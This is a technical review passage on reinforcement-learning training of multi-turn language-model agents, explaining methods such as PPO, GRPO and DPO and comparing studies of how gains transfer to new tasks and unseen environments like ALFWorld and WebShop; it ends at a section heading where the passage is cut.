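# How well multi-turn language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning generalise to new tasks, and why standard methods can fall short

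## Multi-turn agents, the standard training methods and three kinds of new task

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps. At each step it takes an action, such as searching the web, calling a tool, editing a file or questioning a user, and reads the result before acting again. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Success on the training tasks often rises steeply, but success outside the training environment tends to rise much less and sometimes falls. Researchers have variously blamed the algorithms, the attempts the model learns from, the exact form of commands and replies, and the narrowness of the training environments. Most of the controlled evidence comes from models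 of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so applying it to frontier systems requires extrapolation.

### A household task in eight turns

In *ReAct*, a paper on prompting models to mix written reasoning with actions, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) wrote out a sample attempt at a chore in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household work. The instruction is to put a clean lettuce on the dining table. The opening text lists the kitchen's furniture, including thirteen cabinets, a fridge, a sink and a dining table, but not where the lettuce is. The attempt begins with a written guess that a lettuce is likely to be in the fridge or on the table, followed by a command to go to the fridge. The fridge is shut, so the second command opens it, revealing a cup, an egg and two potatoes. The third leads to the dining table, where a lettuce lies among the cutlery. The next four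 commands pick it up, carry it to the sink, wash it and bring it back to the table, and the eighth puts it down.

The model in this role is the agent. A turn is one response from the model, including any written reasoning, followed by one observation, such as the contents of the fridge. A trajectory is the whole record from instruction to final outcome. The environment is the program (in other tasks, a simulated user) that receives the actions, returns the observations and scores the result. Here the score is an outcome reward, a single number given at the end, which is 1 if a clean lettuce is on the table and 0 if not. This number doesn't show that the trip to the fridge was wasted. The problem of working out which turns caused the outcome is called credit assignment.

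Some environments give part marks. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written requests. An attempt ends when the agent buys something, and the reward is

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + [\text{price within limit}]}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

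where the bracket counts 1 if the price is low enough and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{type}}$ cuts the reward for a product of the wrong kind, such as plant-based meat in place of butter. One request asks for black-and-blue sneakers with soft soles that suit rainy weather, for under 90 dollars. That makes two attributes, one option and a price limit. A waterproof pair in the right colour and price range but with hard soles earns 3/4. WebShop's success rate counts only purchases that earn the full 1, so one agent has two quite different scores: the best agent of 2022 averaged 62.4 out of 100 on reward and succeeded outright 28.7% of the time. Anyone comparing WebShop results across papers has to check which of the two numbers is on the page.

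### The formal setting

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, use a formulation that fits most of this research. Let $u$ be the instruction, $a_t$ the agent's response at turn $t$ and $o_t$ the observation that follows. Before turn $t$ the agent has the history

$$h_t = (u, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

and the policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, which is simply the model with weights $\theta$, gives a probability to every possible response. A response consists of many tokens (word fragments), and its probability is the product of theirs. At the end the environment returns $R(\tau)$, a number between 0 and 1 for the whole trajectory $\tau$. Training seeks the weights that maximise the average of $R(\tau)$ over the trajectories the model itself produces.

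Training a model to give a single good answer is a special case, which *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls degenerate because the episode ends after one reply. With several turns, each action affects what the model reads next. An agent that walks to the wrong room then has to act from a history that a better agent would not have produced, and its training may contain few histories like it.

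The agent also lacks some of the relevant information, which is called partial observability. The simulator stores the lettuce's location from the start, but the agent has to look for it. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *LMRL Gym* by running the same text maze twice, once with the agent's coordinates in every observation and once with only the walls around it, so that many squares produced identical text. Every method they tried scored lower without the coordinates. On a scale where 50 is the average of the training data and 100 the maximum, PPO, a widely used method, fell from 79.7 to 42.4. These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. Larger ones may track their position better, but they would still need to gather information before acting on it.

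### The methods that count as standard

In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) say the obvious ways to train a multi-turn agent are methods that worked for single responses and value learning from older reinforcement-learning research. They object that the single-response methods do not explicitly assign credit across turns, and that learned values may generalise poorly when training data are limited. The other off-the-shelf method is GRPO, now probably the most common choice for agents.

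The simplest method, rejection fine-tuning, builds on supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given trajectories word by word. Rejection fine-tuning collects many attempts, discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the rest. Abdulhai and colleagues call it filtered behavioural cloning and run it in two versions. One filters a fixed stock of old trajectories (offline data), while the other keeps sampling new trajectories from the model as it changes (on-policy data). In both versions, the model learns nothing from failed attempts.

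Policy-gradient methods work directly on the average reward. The basic formula is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) \right]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make response $a_t$ more probable. The formula multiplies that direction by the trajectory's reward for every turn, then averages over sampled trajectories. If rewards are only ever 0 or 1, failures contribute nothing and successes count fully, which is the same update as on-policy rejection fine-tuning. The two methods differ once a baseline $b$ is subtracted from the reward, so that $R(\tau) - b$ replaces $R(\tau)$. Failures then get a negative weight, and the model learns to avoid them. A baseline that does not depend on the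 sampled actions leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one and their gradients therefore sum to zero. The baseline reduces variance, the scatter between one batch of samples and the next, which is the main weakness of the basic method. The more turns there are, the more chance events lie between an action and the final score.

The advantage is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. It sets the direction and size of the update, and the remaining methods differ largely in how they estimate it.

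Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) usually takes the expectation from a critic, or value function, which is a second network, typically as large as the model itself, that learns to predict the remaining reward from a given history. Suppose the critic predicts 0.6 for an agent holding an unwashed lettuce at the sink, and the attempt succeeds. The simplest estimate of the advantage is then $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. PPO also limits how far one lucky trajectory can move the policy. It divides an action's new probability by its probability when the model sampled it, and removes the incentive to push this ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and an action had probability 0.10, the objective gives no further benefit in that round for raising the probability above 0.12 if the action was good, or for lowering it below 0.08 if the action was bad.

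The critic itself has to learn from something, and there are two main ways. Monte Carlo learning trains it on the final reward of each trajectory. Temporal-difference (TD) learning trains the estimate for one situation on the estimate for the next:

$$V(h_t) \leftarrow r_t + V(h_{t+1})$$

where $r_t$ is any reward received at turn $t$, usually zero before the end. (A discount factor often shrinks the second term a little.) Imagine that an agent washes the lettuce and then, absurdly, leaves it in the fridge. Monte Carlo learning lowers the critic's estimate for every situation along the way, including the moment at the sink. Under TD learning the situation before washing takes its target from the situation after washing, which may stand at 0.8 thanks to other, successful trajectories, and the blame falls mainly where the attempt went wrong. In principle this lets training combine the good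 parts of several mediocre attempts. The price is that the critic's targets are its own guesses, so an error in one estimate spreads backwards to earlier ones.

A critic can also steer the model at run time, by raising the probability of actions it rates highly. Abdulhai and colleagues used critics this way to compare TD and Monte Carlo learning on offline data. In a fully observed maze, TD learning scored 99.9 and Monte Carlo learning 75.0. Monte Carlo learning did better, by 88 to 75, in a game of guessing someone's home city by asking open-ended questions. They suspect that full TD learning is harder to scale to complex text, but this remains a guess because they tested only small models on a handful of tasks.

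Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a critic nor a separate reward model. Its data are pairs, and for agents a pair can be a successful trajectory $\tau^w$ and a failed one $\tau^l$ at the same task, as in ETO, a 2024 method that Zhang and colleagues describe. Write $D(\tau)$ for the sum, over all turns, of $\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The loss for one pair is

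$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[D(\tau^w) - D(\tau^l)]\big)$$

with $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ a constant that sets how strongly each difference counts. The loss falls as the model shifts probability towards the successful trajectory relative to the failed one. The environment's replies do not appear in $D$, since their probabilities do not depend on the model's weights and cancel. In its usual form DPO learns from a fixed collection of pairs, so situations that the collection misses get no direct training at all.

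Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces the critic with a comparison. DeepSeek's researchers introduced it for mathematical reasoning, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts. The model makes $G$ attempts at the same task, and attempt $i$, with reward $R_i$, gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward of the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

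If one of four attempts at the lettuce task succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a population standard deviation of 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the success an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each failure an advantage of $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. The update then uses PPO's clipping, normally with a penalty for drifting away from the reference model.

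When rewards are 0 or 1 and a fraction $p$ of the attempts in a group succeed, each success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65, whereas if half succeed, every advantage is +1 or -1. Rare successes on hard tasks therefore have a large influence on the update, as do rare failures on easy ones. This effect comes from dividing by the standard deviation, and the textbook lists it among GRPO's biases. If all attempts fail or all succeed, every deviation from the mean is zero and the group provides no training signal.

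Two things change when GRPO is used to train agents instead of single answers. First, the attempts in a group share only their starting point. After the first turn, the agent may be in different rooms in different attempts, so the comparison is fair for whole attempts but much less so for later decisions. Second, all actions in a trajectory receive the same advantage in the formulation given in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026). In the sample attempt, the pointless visit to the fridge would get the same +1.73 as washing the lettuce.

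### The environments that recur

Much of the research uses a small set of text environments. Xi and colleagues train and test on five of them and Liu and colleagues on four, and both groups use ALFWorld and WebShop. Attempts vary a good deal in length. For example, Xi and colleagues cap training attempts at 5 turns in SearchQA and 30 in ALFWorld.

| Environment | What the agent has to do | Typical actions |
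|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Find, clean, heat, cool or move household objects | go to, open, take, put, clean |
| WebShop | Buy a product that fits a written request | search, click |
| BabyAI | Follow instructions such as "go to the yellow ball" in a grid world | turn, move forward, pick up |
| SearchQA | Answer factual questions with the help of a search engine | search, answer |
| TextCraft | Craft Minecraft items out of simpler ones | get, craft, check inventory |
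| Sokoban | Push a box onto a target without trapping it | one move at a time |
| ScienceWorld | Carry out multi-stage experiments in a simulated laboratory | as in ALFWorld, with many more tools and materials |

The environments differ in how much help they give the agent. BabyAI provides a list of valid actions at each step. ALFWorld responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens", so the agent has to work out what was wrong.

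### Three kinds of novelty

Papers use "generalisation" for at least three different tests.

A new task is another task in the training environment. Liu and colleagues define it by splitting one environment's tasks into two sets with no overlap, one for training and one for testing. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) provides such a split, with 3,553 training tasks and two test sets, "seen" (140 tasks in familiar rooms with the objects rearranged) and "unseen" (134 tasks in rooms absent from training). A good score on the "unseen" set is a result about new tasks, not new environments, because the six types of chore, the commands and the style of the replies are the same as in training.

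An unseen environment is one that was not used in training and has its own actions, observations and rules. For example, an agent trained in WebShop, where it searches and clicks, may be tested in ALFWorld, where it has to do things like open drawers.

A changed interface keeps the tasks the same but changes how they are presented to the model, through different tool names, observation formats or prompt wording. This usually means changing the harness, the code that presents the task, tools and history to the model and executes its outputs. WebShop has two interfaces with the same products, requests and rewards. One shows the shop as full web pages and the other as simplified text. People did the tasks on the web pages, while the 2022 models were trained and tested on the text.

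Good results on one of these tests are weak evidence about the others. An agent can do well on new WebShop tasks because it has become better at shopping, or because it has learned how this search engine works and the order of its buttons. A test in an unseen environment changes the commands, background knowledge and goals all at once, so a failure there doesn't show which change caused it. Changing only the interface isolates one cause, reliance on surface form, but an agent that copes with renamed tools may still be unable to plan a laboratory experiment.

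ALFWorld's first results already show that a small drop on one kind of new task does not guarantee a small drop on another. Shridhar and colleagues trained a small text agent to imitate a rule-based expert across all six types of chore. In the text simulation, it succeeded on 40% of tasks in familiar rooms and 35% in new ones, a modest drop. When they connected it to a visual simulator of the same rooms, success was 19% and 10%. Replacing the template instructions there with goals that people had phrased in their own words reduced it to 8% and 3%, though the goals were of the same kind. The size of that last drop is weak evidence about today's systems, because this agent did not learn by reinforcement and a current language model has no trouble with "rinse" in place of "clean".

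The interface can also determine whether training works at all. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced no meaningful gains for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Sokoban when the grid was laid out as a matrix, as in earlier work. For their experiments, they instead listed the coordinates of the walls, the box, the player and the target. Findings about what an agent learns from Sokoban therefore depend partly on how the game is represented in text.

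### Gain, no change and loss

Poor generalisation can mean three different outcomes, which need different explanations. Each is defined by comparison with the model's score in the test environment before reinforcement learning. Xi and colleagues report examples of all three, in models of 3 or 7 billion parameters.

After training in WebShop, their 7-billion-parameter model gained 57.9 points there and 7.1 points in TextCraft, a small positive transfer to a task it had not trained on. The 3-billion-parameter model learned ALFWorld almost perfectly, but this did not transfer to SearchQA, where its score went from 23.66 to 23.50. Training in BabyAI made the larger model worse at WebShop, where its score fell from 28.59 to 10.25.

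A difference of a point or two could easily be chance, because the test sets hold between 90 and 400 tasks, even though each score averages eight attempts per task. Averages over several environments can also hide large changes in individual ones. The model trained on BabyAI lost 3.23 points on average across the four other environments, but it dropped 18 points in WebShop, gained almost 6 in TextCraft and barely changed in the other two.

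Forgetting is measured against a different baseline, which is the model's score at the end of the earlier training stage, before it trains in another environment. The larger model scored 80.88 in TextCraft after training there, and 71.63 after further training on SearchQA. This was a loss, but the score was still far above the 33.63 it started from.

An agent that trains on household chores and does not improve on other tasks may have learned only skills specific to chores. A fall from 28.59 to 10.25 is harder to explain, because the model could do more of those tasks before training. The training must have overwritten that ability or taught a habit that interferes with it.

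## How much of the gain carries over to new tasks and unseen environments

Xi and colleagues saw no loss like the one in WebShop when they tested agents on new tasks in the environment where the agents had trained. Most of what an agent gains on one set of tasks carries over to other tasks in the same environment, even harder ones, but little carries over to a different environment.

### New tasks in the training environment

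This study used two Qwen2.5 models, 3B and 7B. Xi and colleagues sorted each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how well the untrained 7B model did in eight attempts. They trained one copy of the model on only the easy tasks and another on only the hard tasks, then tested both copies on a separate set of hard tasks.

| Score on hard test tasks, 7B | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
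|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |

In WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI, training on easy tasks alone produced more than 90% of the improvement that training on hard tasks did. The share was about three quarters in TextCraft and just under two thirds in SearchQA. This may be because easy and hard household chores need the same few routines, whereas a hard factual question may require a search strategy that easy questions never require.

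Some of the rise may come from how the tasks were split. Tasks were classed as hard because the untrained model did badly on them, so a few will be in the hard set through bad luck, and their scores would rise a little on a second try without any training. With eight attempts per task, this effect can't account for anything close to 60 points.

Xi and colleagues conclude that models learn more from hard tasks than from easy ones. Over the full test sets, this held in four of the five environments for the 7B model but only two for the 3B model. The smaller model may have had too little to learn from. It solved 2.3% of the hard TextCraft tasks before training, so most groups of attempts would at first have given GRPO no signal. Training on easy tasks first and hard ones afterwards beat a random mixture in seven of ten comparisons, by less than three points each time.

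The trained agents were also more efficient. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, the 3B model averaged 4.19 turns, down from 10.76, and wrote about 161 tokens per attempt, down from 625.

### AppWorld: 24 scenarios and some unfamiliar apps

An earlier experiment with a larger model gave a similar result. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in AppWorld, which simulates nine consumer apps that the agent operates by writing Python code. In one typical request, the user owes two friends money for a trip, and the agent has to find the amounts in their text messages and pay them through Venmo. Automatic tests check that the agent made the requested changes and no others. The training set had only 24 scenarios, each in three variants.

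Their algorithm, LOOP, is a form of PPO without a critic. It makes six attempts at each task and compares each attempt with the average of the other five:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

where $R_i$ is the fraction of tests that attempt $i$ passes. If one attempt passes everything and the others pass nothing, the success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −0.2. Unlike GRPO, LOOP doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

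Success on held-out tasks rose from 39.2% to 71.3%, a gain of 32 points. On a separate "challenge" split, whose tasks need more complex sequences of actions and involve apps absent from training, it rose from 21.0% to 45.7%, a gain of 25 points. Because the challenge tasks are harder as well as less familiar, we can't tell how much of the difference between the two gains is due to the new apps.

An unfamiliar app is a milder test than a new environment, because the agent still writes Python in the same interpreter and can look up every function in the built-in documentation. Training increased documentation lookups by about 60%. The trained agent also used words such as "assuming" about a thirtieth as often in its written reasoning, and gave up after a failed call about a third as often. These habits should help with almost any app, which may be why so much of the gain carried over.

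It is surprising that training on only 72 tasks was enough for the agent to generalise. Chen and colleagues expected a capable algorithm to memorise the tasks, and they suggest that variety in the agent's attempts prevented this. When they ran the trained agent 100 times on one task, 98 runs succeeded, and 94 of those used a sequence of calls that no other run used. They did not test whether reducing this variety would harm generalisation, so their explanation remains a conjecture. It is consistent with the result of training the same model to imitate AppWorld's reference solutions, which reduced success on the held-out tasks to 6.2%, far below the untrained model's rate.

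The choice of algorithm also made a large difference. GRPO reached 58.0% on the ordinary tasks and 39.5% on the challenge tasks. PPO with a learned critic reached 50.8% and 26.4%, although Chen and colleagues note that PPO was less stable and needed more tuning. Each figure averages five evaluations of one selected checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), so the figures don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

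### Unseen environments: a small average and a wide spread

Xi and colleagues trained a separate agent in each of five environments and tested every agent in all five. Scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the environment where the agent was trained. In the other four, they rose by an average of 3.32 points for the 3B model and 3.44 for the 7B model, or about 7% and 8% of the average gain in the training environment.

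The next table gives the change in score for the 7B model, with the home gains on the diagonal.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

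Training in SearchQA produced the largest rise. It raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, a bigger gain than in SearchQA itself. In individual attempts examined by Xi and colleagues, the untrained model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search bar, while the model trained in SearchQA searched for the key details and picked the relevant facts out of the results page.

Xi and colleagues attribute the drop in WebShop score after BabyAI training to the agent's learned dependence on BabyAI's lists of valid actions. But the 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training. Either the dependence affects only one of the two model sizes, or chance in a single training run strongly affected these scores. It is hard to tell which, because the published table gives no spread over repeated runs.

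Across both model sizes, 12 of the 40 scores in unseen environments fell, nine of them by less than 2.5 points. The other three drops were larger: the 7B model trained on BabyAI fell 18.3 points on WebShop, the 7B model trained on SearchQA fell 9.8 points on ALFWorld, and the 3B model trained on BabyAI fell 8.7 points on ALFWorld.

The gain also depends heavily on the test environment. Averaged over the agents trained in other environments, the 7B model gained 10.6 points in BabyAI and about 4 each in TextCraft and WebShop, but it gained nothing in SearchQA and lost 1.4 points in ALFWorld. The 3B model also made no progress on average in SearchQA or ALFWorld. More than half of the 7B model's apparent transfer comes from BabyAI, a grid world that lists the valid moves. Excluding it lowers the average gain from 3.44 to 1.65 points.

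Xi and colleagues attribute the difficulty of ALFWorld and SearchQA to strict command checking combined with sparse feedback. This can't be the full explanation, because they classify TextCraft as having both properties, yet agents trained in other environments improved on it. They also note that TextCraft and BabyAI need little background knowledge. This helps explain the difficulty of SearchQA, which depends on world knowledge, but not that of ALFWorld, which they classify as needing none.

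The conference version of the study, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, has a new title. Its abstract now describes transfer to unseen environments as "unstable", which fits the table better than the earlier version's "weaker".

### How the agents fail away from home

Xi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to sort the failed attempts into eight types. In WebShop, contradictions and forgotten steps made up 4.3% of failures for agents trained there and 21.9% for agents trained in other environments. WebShop's result pages contain a lot of text, and the agents trained elsewhere seem to have lost track of it.

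In SearchQA, by contrast, training in the environment did not stop the agent from guessing or making up answers instead of searching. This accounted for 23.8% of its failures, compared with 21.2% for agents trained elsewhere. The SearchQA-trained agent did learn to refine a query after a bad result. In one recorded case, an agent trained in ALFWorld kept sending almost the same search and getting the same replies until it failed.

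In every environment, more than a tenth of the failures came from agents that had settled on an answer and stopped checking it. Xi and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence after training. Their breakdown compares trained agents in familiar and unseen environments but omits the untrained model, which may have stopped checking just as early.

### A similar experiment with mostly losses

Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and got a much worse result. They trained the model on one environment at a time, either with no supervised training beforehand or after supervised training to imitate recorded attempts in ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. The table gives success rates in per cent.

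| Starting model | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warm-up | (before RL) | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| | ALFWorld | 73.0 | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| | WebShop | 10.8 | 58.0 | 12.8 | – |
| | Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | 48.5 | – |
| With warm-up | (before RL) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| | ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| | WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
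| | Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| | ScienceWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Sixteen of the 18 scores in unseen environments fell. Without the warm-up, training on ALFWorld cut the WebShop score from 34.4 to 15.2, and training on WebShop cut the ALFWorld score from 25.8 to 10.8. The only two rises, of 1.5 and 0.3 points, were in Sokoban, where the model's starting score was already low. The average change was −9.5 points without the warm-up and about −4 with it.

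Liu and colleagues report inconsistent WebShop scores after ALFWorld training. Their comparison of warm-up and no warm-up gives 10.8 and 17.8, while three of their other tables give 15.2 and 30.5. Both pairs show a loss, but they differ considerably in how much the warm-up reduces it.

### Why one study finds small gains and the other losses

The two studies share only two environments, ALFWorld and WebShop, but they disagree even on the pairs that both cover, so the differences in their environments don't fully explain the disagreement.

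| Change in score | Xi and colleagues, 3B | Xi and colleagues, 7B | Liu and colleagues, no warm-up | Liu and colleagues, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld training, WebShop test | +6.6 | +5.7 | −19.2 | −7.8 |
| WebShop training, ALFWorld test | +9.9 | −2.4 | −15.0 | −4.9 |

The algorithm is an unlikely explanation too, because both groups used GRPO with eight attempts per task. Initial ability is also an unlikely explanation. Before training, the 7B Qwen model scored 26.6 in ALFWorld and 28.6 in WebShop, and the Llama model scored 25.8 and 34.4.

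The starting checkpoint clearly matters, and it is the only difference between the studies that has been tested directly. Liu and colleagues found smaller performance losses in ALFWorld and WebShop after a warm-up that covered both. But Xi and colleagues found gains starting from ordinary instruction-tuned models with no warm-up of this kind, so the warm-up can't explain why the studies' results differ.

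The turn limits also differ. Xi and colleagues allowed 20 turns in every test, while Liu and colleagues allowed 50 in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that the advantage of trained agents over untrained ones shrinks, and on some tasks reverses, when few turns are available, although they measured this in the agents' own training environments. If the same holds elsewhere, the limit of 50 should have made Liu and colleagues' ALFWorld results look better, not worse.

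The gap between the studies is as large as 25 points for agents trained on ALFWorld and tested on WebShop. Differences in when each group tests its agent during training, or in whether it averages over several checkpoints, probably explain only a small part of this gap. When Liu and colleagues doubled the length of Sokoban training, the gain on Sokoban itself rose from 36.0 to 67.9 points without warm-up, but scores in the other environments changed by at most 3.3 points, with or without warm-up.

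A difference in scoring is harder to rule out. Liu and colleagues report success rates on a small version of WebShop with 1,000 products. Xi and colleagues list WebShop among the environments that give partial credit. If their score includes partial credit, it can rise even when the agent completes no more tasks. Scoring the same attempts both ways would settle this, but neither group reports doing so.

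The rewards differ too. Liu and colleagues gave 10 for a success, 0 for a failure and a penalty of 0.1 for each invalid action. The form of a reward can decide whether transfer is positive or negative. *TIER* (2026) compares several copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on the same 1,240 examples with different rewards. Each was tested on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which measures whether a model calls software functions correctly. Before this training, the model scored 64.3. One reward raised the score to 68.9 and a simple one raised it to 66.3, but a third, called ToolRL, lowered it to 37.3. The ToolRL model had apparently learned to call a tool whatever the question, as its accuracy on requests that no available tool could serve fell from 79% to below 1%.

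The two studies also used different base models, Llama and Qwen. Neither group trained the other's, so we can't tell from these studies whether Llama loses old skills more easily than Qwen. In *CAST*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Sokoban, Minesweeper and Rush Hour, and report positive transfer to both ALFWorld and WebShop, whereas Liu and colleagues' Llama model got worse at both after Sokoban training. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues also trained on two games besides Sokoban and scored every move with a game solver, so the base model is again only one of several differences.

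The base model, the scoring and the reward are therefore the main possible explanations for this disagreement, but none has been tested. An easy first test would be to run Liu and colleagues' ALFWorld and WebShop training on the 7B Qwen model, changing nothing else.

### Larger models and broader training sets

The results in the two transfer tables come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Reports on larger models describe better transfer, but those models are usually trained on many more kinds of task, so size is rarely the only difference.

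The most detailed study is *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), from Surge AI, a company that supplies training data. Mehta and colleagues trained a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters, about 10 billion active at a time, on 363 office and computer tasks in 27 categories. A successful attempt typically takes 30 to 40 turns. They first trained the model to imitate 3,000 successful trajectories from a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning on the same tasks. They tested it on 40 held-out tasks and five outside benchmarks.

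| Test | What it involves | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks | Same kinds of task as in training | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across many software applications | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing problems in real code repositories | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service with a simulated user | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL-V4 | Function calling | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Difficult work on a command line | 44.9 | 47.7 |

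The average gain on outside benchmarks is 5.4 points, or about 30% of the gain on held-out tasks. This share is higher than the 7% or 8% in Xi and colleagues' experiments, but it is imprecise because the held-out gain was measured on only 40 tasks, of which the agent solved 4 before training and 11 after. The largest outside gain, on Toolathlon, is also the least surprising, since the training tasks reused some of that benchmark's tools.

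The coding results are more convincing, because no training task involved software engineering. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of attempts in which the agent ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, although no part of the reward was for testing. Mehta and colleagues can't show that reinforcement learning caused the transfer, because they ran the full procedure once and did not evaluate the two stages separately. The imitation stage may have produced much of it.

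Other reports describe gains of similar size. After training in a simulated customer-support business, the model in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) went from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon and gained 7.4 points on the retail part of τ²-Bench. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), reinforcement learning on about 2,000 tasks, filtered from a collection spanning 1,000 synthetic environments, added 9.8 points on the same retail test and 7.8 on MCP-Atlas, another tool-use benchmark. Positive results like these may overstate how well gains usually transfer, because much of this work presents a new training method or environment, and a failure to transfer would be awkward to publish alongside it.

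Some evidence suggests that model size alone doesn't produce transfer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) compared two forms of reinforcement learning on a model much larger than those of Xi and Liu. Training on a wide range of synthetic agent tasks substantially improved results on three tool-use benchmarks, but training only on coding and search did not improve them. The paper does not report a collapse of the kind Liu and colleagues saw.

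Small models can improve substantially when their training is broad. In *Firefly* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on calls to many real software services. Its success rate on τ²-Bench rose from 49.1% to 62.7% in retail and from 36.5% to 52.5% in airline service, but only from 18.9% to 20.4% in telecoms. Small models tend to gain less from narrower training. In *SEAL* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning on 400 function-calling examples moved Qwen2.5 models' scores by about one point on average on benchmarks with unfamiliar tools. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on Booking.com's services gained 1.8 points overall on BFCL, though its web search score rose more, from 3.5% to 10.5%.

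These comparisons are only weak evidence that breadth of training, rather than model size, is the explanation, because the models, tests and amounts of training all differ. None of the reports on larger models repeats the design of Xi and Liu, which uses one narrow environment for training and several unrelated ones for testing, so we don't yet know whether a frontier model would suffer the same losses.

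The gain also depends on how similar the new task is to the training tasks. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model (3 billion active) trained on computer-generated problems. Its score rose by 0.56 on new problems of the trained kinds and by 0.63 on unfamiliar problems with a related structure. It rose by only 0.24 and 0.16 on two groups of problems that changed the structure of the decisions or restricted how the agent could probe for information. On ten parts of BFCL, a benchmark unrelated to the generated problems, the model gained 2.84 points out of 100.

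Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, found a similar dependence on structure in a 4-billion-parameter model. They trained it separately on six games, including price haggling, job negotiations and calendar scheduling, and tested each version on all six. Training on one game improved performance on others with a similar structure. Training on one broad game, with several issues to bargain over, helped on nearly all of the others, while training on games with an unusual structure helped on none.

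Almost all of the gain can carry over to a new subject if the task's structure stays the same. In a tool-use experiment from *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), an agent trained by reinforcement learning reached 87.8% accuracy in a new domain, which was 96% of its accuracy in the training domain. The untrained model reached 26.8% in the new domain. An agent trained by imitation kept only 72% of its accuracy. The reinforcement-learning agent kept 77% after 80 training steps and passed 95% only after 240.

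## The view that learned value functions generalise poorly

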